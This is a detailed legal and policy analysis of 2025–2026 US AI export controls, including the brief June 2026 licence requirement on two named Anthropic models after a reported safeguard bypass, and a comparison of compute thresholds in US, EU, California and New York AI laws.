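BIS built the November rule around the movement of chips because it was less clear whether the agency could regulate access to computing power directly. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would settle that question. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let BIS control foreign persons' use of listed items through the internet or a cloud service. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* noted that the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the Senate version.

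The bill would reach further than the November rule in at least one respect, because it would cover some foreign access to computers in the United States, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The rule controls exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover a chip that stays in an American data centre, even if a Chinese company rents it from abroad. The institute calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

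Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud companies to need stronger customer verification and records of individual transactions under the bill. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that the bill and a related one on AI systems would probably restrict foreign adversaries, but warns that they would also limit innovation in the United States. The effect on innovation would depend on the rules BIS wrote, and above all on whether it exempted small customers, as it did in November.

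### Controlling the machine and its user

Supporters of the November rule see it as closing an obvious gap. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) essentially argues that if the government bars a company from buying a chip because of what the company might do with it, letting the company rent the same chip elsewhere makes little sense.

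Controlling chips also avoids several problems with 4E091. Officials don't have to decide which models are dangerous, choose benchmarks, or work out how much computation went into synthetic data. An exporter can find a chip's TPP from its specifications before anyone has trained a model on it. Auditors can also count chips because they are physical objects, although the 50,000 that Nvidia initially couldn't find suggest that this can be difficult.

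The drawback is that the same chip can train a weapons model or recommend products to shoppers. This makes it more like a machine tool on the nuclear dual-use list than a centrifuge part on the trigger list. The exemption for recommender systems depends on what customers do with the chips, which a cloud company may not be able to see. A customer could rent 5,000 chips for a shopping site and later use some of them for training. The rule covers such a change of use, but it can be enforced only if somebody notices the change. The nuclear suppliers' catch-all rule also depends on knowledge of the buyer. BIS has tried to make up for gaps in companies' knowledge by requiring them to investigate.

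Chip controls do even less to limit the use of finished models. Running Meta's 405-billion-parameter model takes about a dozen chips, far fewer than the 760 or so that a Chinese company can rent without reaching the threshold. The November rule will therefore do little to stop someone who steals or buys the weights of a closed model of that size from using them. 4E091 at least required a licence for a sale. BIS gave up a weak control over the spread of existing models and strengthened its control over who can train new ones.

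Lawyers at Morrison Foerster have raised narrower objections. They call BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", which seems fair given the opinions of 2009 and 2014. They also recommend that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up connected data centres. An operator with sites in several countries might cross the threshold even if no single site comes close to it.

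The control also depends on correctly identifying the user. Before November, Megaspeed's status as a Singaporean company could decide whether its purchases needed a licence. Now its customers matter as well, so putting a foreign company between Nvidia and Alibaba is less useful. A Chinese customer might instead rent through a foreign intermediary. BIS covers indirect access for that reason, but tracing who is behind a rental can be difficult.

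Rules based on ownership can change as quickly as performance limits, and for reasons unrelated to technology. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the same month that it put off applying the rule to affiliates, BIS was telling data centres to check who ultimately owned their customers.

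## The June 2026 licence requirement on two named Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, while BIS was leaving entry 4E091 unenforced, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive either of two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter identified the models by name and contained no compute threshold, benchmark score or other test that would distinguish them from others. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, described the requirement as the first export control to target specific AI models. Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, and no court has decided whether the department had the power to impose it.

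### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

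Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The Commerce letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

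Under these rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. This includes a Canadian working in California on a temporary visa. An American in Paris is not a foreign person but is in a foreign destination. If using the models counted as an export, Anthropic needed to know each user's location and nationality. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

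Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipients were organisations named in an annex (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

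The version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, because they could vet a short list of organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to.

On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models and that the controls "are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day.

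### What Anthropic agreed to

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, one of which was to look for security problems and deal with them proactively, DW reported. Anthropic published its own list of four commitments:

- It will give government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
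- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also worked with the government on a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

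Anthropic's published commitments are looser than licence conditions because they carry no stated penalty, whereas an exporter who breaks a licence condition commits a violation. Commerce can still send another letter, though. On 26 June Lutnick expressly kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

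### Two accounts of the risk

The reason given in the June 12 letter was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not include evidence of this risk.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller public account by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. A senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" in its response, according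 to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed but thought it minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but so could every model Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

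The administration's worry is easier to understand given that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. Safeguards were most of the difference between Fable 5, which was public, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic would give only to trusted partners. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, and someone who found one gap in them might find a worse one.

The public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. The company has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but it named the models it used for comparison. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The administration did not publish its technical case.

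It is harder to say whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request. Reuters reports that the government approached the company on the same Friday as the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to respond. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

### The powers Commerce cited

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a published rule. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter cited one regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, and one statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1).

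The regulation covers any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list, so Commerce did not need 4E091 or a new code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use an item for, or divert it to, a military-intelligence purpose in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

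The regulation defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly. The item has to help develop, produce, operate or maintain listed military equipment, or go into that equipment, in support of an armed forces intelligence organisation. A Russian military intelligence officer who asked Fable 5 to find flaws in a hospital's software might not meet this definition, because the software isn't military equipment.

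The letter also covered every country, although the regulation concerns only a small group of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Commerce could answer that the regulation mentions diversion and that a customer in Canada could pass a model's answers to someone in Russia, but the same reasoning would support a worldwide licence requirement for many products sold online.

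The statute raises a different problem. The text published by govinfo sets out two stages. First, several agencies identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider foreign development of the technologies, the effect of controls on American developers, and whether controls would work. The process must include public notice and comment. Second, the Commerce Secretary controls the technologies "identified pursuant to" that process, and may at first do so by informing a person that a licence is required.

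The interim power therefore saves time at the second stage but doesn't obviously remove the first. Two models that had been out for three days can't have gone through their own comment period. Commerce might have relied on an earlier identification of a broader category of AI, but it didn't say so. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The statute also requires the Secretary of State to propose any identified technology to the international export-control groups. If a group has not added the technology after three years, the agency concerned may decide whether the United States should continue to control it alone. Congress evidently did not intend these controls to stay unilateral by default, though the Anthropic control ended long before the three-year point.

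### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Even if Commerce could control the two models, it still had to show that a customer who uses one receives an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The deemed-export rule, which applies to foreign persons inside the country, covers technology and source code "but not object code", the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

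A customer of Fable 5 receives only text, not the model's weights. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to restrict: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. The law applies differently to each.

| Transaction | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer on a temporary visa handles the weights at Anthropic's office | the model itself | probably, as a deemed export |
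| A Canadian in San Jose on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to tidy up a program | a reply | doubtful, because nobody has released the model's technology |
| The same Canadian does this from Vancouver | a reply | doubtful, because the model has not left the country |
| A customer abroad obtains unpublished information needed to develop a controlled cyber tool | the information | arguably, but the export is the answer, not the model |

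A control on weights would therefore have applied to few people outside Anthropic. Rozenshtein points out that it could have been counterproductive, because some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards may have been foreign nationals.

The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the model's reply as a release of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing also support this view, and Rozenshtein reads the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use.

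Commerce's best reply is probably to argue that access to a hosted model releases the technology gradually, because a foreign developer can distil the model and acquire some of what makes its weights valuable without ever seeing them. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek were distilling its models.

The Harvard essay counters by comparing a model's answers to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, although this is difficult and inefficient. Even so, under the regulation, giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. If the chance of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the chance of distilling a model should make sharing its answers one.

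This argument works best for foreign users inside the United States. The object-code exception applies only to deemed exports, so sending a controlled program abroad is an export whether it is sent as source code or object code. For the developer in Vancouver, the better argument is that Anthropic sent a reply and kept the model.

Distillation takes a great many answers, so it might justify a limit on the number of queries or a licence for very heavy users, but it is a poor reason to require a licence for someone's first prompt. BIS knew about the technique when it wrote 4E091, which counted operations used to generate synthetic data, and still did not restrict access to hosted models.

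A theory that treats individual answers as controlled technology fits the government's stated fear better. The EAR define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and some answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But Commerce didn't say which answers or which controlled items it meant. To justify blocking every answer in advance, it would have had to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

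The Harvard essay also considers whether the Treasury Department's sanctions powers would have been a better basis for the requirement, since sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It concludes that they would have been shakier, partly because Congress has barred the Treasury from using them to control "informational materials". The essay says the EAR have no such limit. But the statute Commerce cited cannot be used to control anything described in the provision that sets this limit, so Commerce may have faced the same limit.

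Commerce never publicly defended a theory of what counts as release. The sentence that Bloomberg quoted from the June 12 letter refers to exporting the models and doesn't mention prompts or customer accounts. Anthropic could have read it as a rule about weights alone and kept the service running, but few companies would test that reading under threat of criminal penalties. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote about letting trusted partners "access" Mythos 5, which suggests that Anthropic understood the department correctly.

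### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the US government over the shutdown. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company told a federal court in Washington that the shutdown threatened its existence.

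Legion sued on 23 June. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes and broke the law on how agencies make decisions, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. It also argued that the models' answers were informational materials. It asked the court to set the order aside and to block enforcement in the meantime.

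The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers argued that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The case set no precedent. Commerce could send a similar letter to another company, which would know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

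### A name compared with a number

The United States controlled supercomputers by name in the 1980s, before it switched to a speed threshold. The Anthropic letter brought back the older method, which has some advantages.

The licence requirement took effect within hours, three days after the models came out. Commerce could end it with a letter, whereas BIS took eighteen months to delete 4E091. A compute threshold set in advance could not have accounted for a flaw that somebody found in June.

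Naming the models meant that nobody had to estimate training compute, trace synthetic data or work out which published model was the best, but it was still unclear which versions the requirement covered. The sentence quoted by Bloomberg refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", while a passage quoted in the Harvard essay names version 5 of each. An update called Fable 5.1 might therefore have needed a licence under the first wording but perhaps not under the second.

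A more serious weakness of identifying a model by name is that Anthropic can change its safeguards, which were what concerned officials about Fable 5, without changing the name. The Fable 5 that returned in July had a new classifier, so in the relevant respect it was a different product. Training compute has much the same weakness, because a model trained with 10^26 operations has the same count whether or not its safeguards work.

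Developers can see in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but they can't plan around a list of named models that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, but it did not foresee the letter, and its customers had even less warning.

The letter looks weakest on equal treatment. If Anthropic's tests are right, GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government, but Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The letter also does nothing about Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese developer. A compute threshold at least applies to every developer under American jurisdiction, but it can still be unfair by treating two models alike because they used the same amount of computation when one is far more dangerous.

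OpenAI also faced a restriction. On 26 June, the day of the partial relief, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. DW reported that the government had requested this limit. Because the limit applied from launch, OpenAI did not have to withdraw a model from existing customers.

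The administration's history with Anthropic made the difference in treatment look worse. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. A federal judge in California later ruled that the label was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In a separate case, a divided appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models, and the company has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

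This doesn't show that Commerce acted out of hostility, since it had a report from a credible partner and lifted the control quickly. But without a published criterion, outsiders could not check whether Commerce would have treated another company the same way. A criterion would also have protected the department from suspicion.

A control that names specific models is also difficult to challenge. Critics could question the 10^26 threshold in 4E091, and a developer could dispute whether its model had reached it, but the Anthropic letter contained no measurement to dispute. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had followed the statutory process, and what would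 persuade it to lift the control.

Anthropic did not object to a government being able to stop a release. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the June letter at least plausible, but calls the letter "standardless" and thinks Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

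Anthropic has begun drafting one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first point. With a published scale, officials could act quickly against a named model and still give a reason that others could test. But some of the companies drafting the standard develop models it would cover, and the proposal doesn't set a score at which a government should step in.

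## Training-compute thresholds in AI safety laws

Entry 4E091 and the June 2026 letter both used licence requirements, which can stop a developer from supplying a model. Other laws use training compute to decide which developers must test their models, publish their safety plans or report accidents. A developer may train and sell a model above the threshold if it meets these duties. Similarly, the nuclear trigger lists allow the sale of a reactor pump if inspectors can check the reactor's fuel. But the AI laws place duties on the developer, whereas nuclear safeguards apply in the buyer's country.

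The main examples are US Executive Order 14110, the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The comparison here uses a hypothetical company that has revenue of $2 billion a year and offers a general-purpose language model in Europe, California and New York. The company trains the model with 5 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter model. It later trains the model further with 6 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

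### Executive Order 14110 and the origin of 10^26

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

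A company had to report any training under way or planned, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

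The Commerce Secretary was supposed to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, define which models the duty covered, and update the definition regularly. Until there was a definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. The order doesn't explain either number. Meta's largest model of the following year was trained with well under 10^26 operations, so that threshold was probably meant for the next generation of models. The biological threshold is presumably lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

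Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds are roughly consistent. The cluster would need about 100,000 chips of the kind Meta used, roughly six times as many as in Meta's training run.

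The company in the example would not have had to report its original model unless the training data were mainly biological. The further training would have taken the model past 10^26 operations. The order didn't specify whether later training counts, but "trained using" more than 10^26 operations most naturally includes it. On that reading, the company would have had to report its plan before starting the further training.

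Commerce had not adopted final conditions when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. The interim figure of 10^26 outlasted the order because BIS had already used it in 4E091, and California and New York later wrote it into their laws. None of the three remaining laws has a lower threshold for biological models.

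### The European presumption at 10^25

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Developers at the lower level must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to these duties, if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program or a weather model isn't general-purpose, even if it took ten times as much computation. A model that only reads and writes protein sequences probably isn't general-purpose either.

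The higher level is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law currently presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category (European Commission, *Article 51*). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this as an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. It is a tenth of the American figure, although both date from 2023 and were meant to cover frontier models.

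Developers at this level must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-weight models are not exempt, whereas 4E091 did not cover them.

The Act counts cumulative compute. Under the guidelines, a developer must include pre-training, fine-tuning and the compute used to produce any existing weights that it merges into the model. It need not count safety testing, failed experiments or the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. All operations count equally, whatever their precision.

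The computation used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold if the data is private but not if it is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from the rest of the internet. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 operations generating text and 8 × 10^24 training a model on it. If the text is private, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Publishing the text lowers the total to 8 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, without changing the model's abilities.

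*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the developer is expected to estimate the training compute before pre-training starts. The company in the example plans to use five times the threshold, so it would normally have to notify the Commission well before the model was finished.

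The company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that moves over time, so this argument becomes easier as other developers' models improve. In late 2026, when the largest training runs are well past 10^26, a company with a model at 5 × 10^25 might have a reasonable case. But the company has to supply the evidence, and the duties continue while the Commission considers it. The company can't rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not a reason to be excused from them.

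If the company trained the model further itself, its existing duties in Europe would continue, because the Commission treats everything the original developer does after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### When another company does the further training

Under the guidelines, however, a second company that trains the model further normally becomes responsible for the new version if its training uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

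The second company would therefore not have these duties if it added 10^25 operations, but if it added 6 × 10^25, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission itself. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee how such extensive changes will affect the risks.

But the second company may not know how much computation the original model took. If it can't reasonably find out or estimate the figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company that added 10^25 operations would then be covered. This rule may encourage companies to build on models with disclosed training compute, but it also makes one company's legal duties depend on what another discloses.

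The one-third rule is only indicative, and the guidelines are not binding on developers or courts. When the Commission wrote them, it expected few modifications to reach the limit. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computation. A fixed limit would have let people make much greater changes to small models than to large ones.

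### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material modification.

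The law, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, adds a revenue test. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model and must report serious safety incidents to the state. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

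At 5 × 10^25 operations, the company in the example has no duties under SB 53, despite its revenue of $2 billion. After the further training, it has the full set of duties. If its revenue were $200 million, it would have only the lighter duties.

The result is less clear if a second company adds the 6 × 10^25 operations. The finished model has taken more than 10^26 operations to train, so it is a frontier model, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train it. The first company used 5 × 10^25 and the second used 6 × 10^25, so on a natural reading neither is covered. In Europe the second company would be covered because it used 120% of the computing power used to train the original model.

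New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's.

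New York's original RAISE Act bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes a threshold of more than $100 million in compute costs for a model. The bill also required a developer to have spent more than $100 million in total, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version uses California's definition of a covered model and $500 million revenue test.

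The New York and California laws still differ on reporting deadlines and penalties. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A European fine of 3% of turnover could cost the company in the example $60 million.

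The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with lighter and heavier duties like California's, according to Davis Polk. A federal executive order directed agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act in court.

### The four laws compared

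The last three rows show how each law applies to the company in the example or, for the executive order, how it would have applied while in force.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Compute counted | Training; no detailed rules | Pre-training, later training and private synthetic data | Original run and later material modifications | As in California |
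| Other tests | None | Commission can designate a model below the threshold | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| Main duties | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a risk framework | Similar, with faster incident reports |
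| Who can change the number | Commerce Secretary | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature | Legislature |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked January 2025 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Model at 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered |
| Same company adds 6 × 10^25 | Probably covered | Duties continue | Covered, heavier duties | Covered from January 2027, heavier duties |
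| Another company adds 6 × 10^25 | Unclear | Second company covered | Apparently neither company covered | Probably as in California |

### Why legislators added revenue tests

A compute threshold covers more developers over time because computation keeps getting cheaper. A university or start-up may later be able to afford a training run that only a few companies could afford in 2023. A revenue test keeps the heavier duties on companies that can pay for lawyers and safety staff. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the lighter transparency report for developers below $500 million in revenue as one of the changes to the bill.

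The revenue test is weak because revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors, earn $50 million a year and spend $300 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's original cost test would have covered it in full. The amended law would impose only the lighter duties, even though its model might be as capable as those of much larger companies. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could release several models before the heavier duties apply.

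On the other hand, revenue is easier to verify. Companies already keep audited accounts, while the cost of a training run depends on the price assigned to chips the developer owns or gets at a discount. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous and require further legislation.

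A revenue test can only narrow the group of developers that the compute threshold selects. It cannot bring under the law a company with billions in revenue that reaches a dangerous capability with 9 × 10^25 operations.

### Why Europe added a power to designate models

The EU lets the Commission designate efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, this power complements the threshold by covering models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

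Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the annex that the Commission must apply. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but the Commission must still weigh this with the other criteria.

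A mixture-of-experts model such as Trinity Large or a distilled model with a low official compute total could come under the Act this way. The annex lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, but the model must still be general-purpose.

Designation singles out one model, as Commerce's letter to Anthropic did, but the Commission has to apply published criteria. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so companies can see whether it treats their competitors the same way. The developer takes on the duties when it learns of the decision, but designation doesn't stop it from selling the model or customers from using it.

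The Commission can restrict or recall a model if the developer breaks the rules. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and has formal powers to use if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

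### Who can move the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule that EU legislators authorise it to make without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments each have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

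From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Under an earlier bill, SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year with the approval of a new board, according to the California Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

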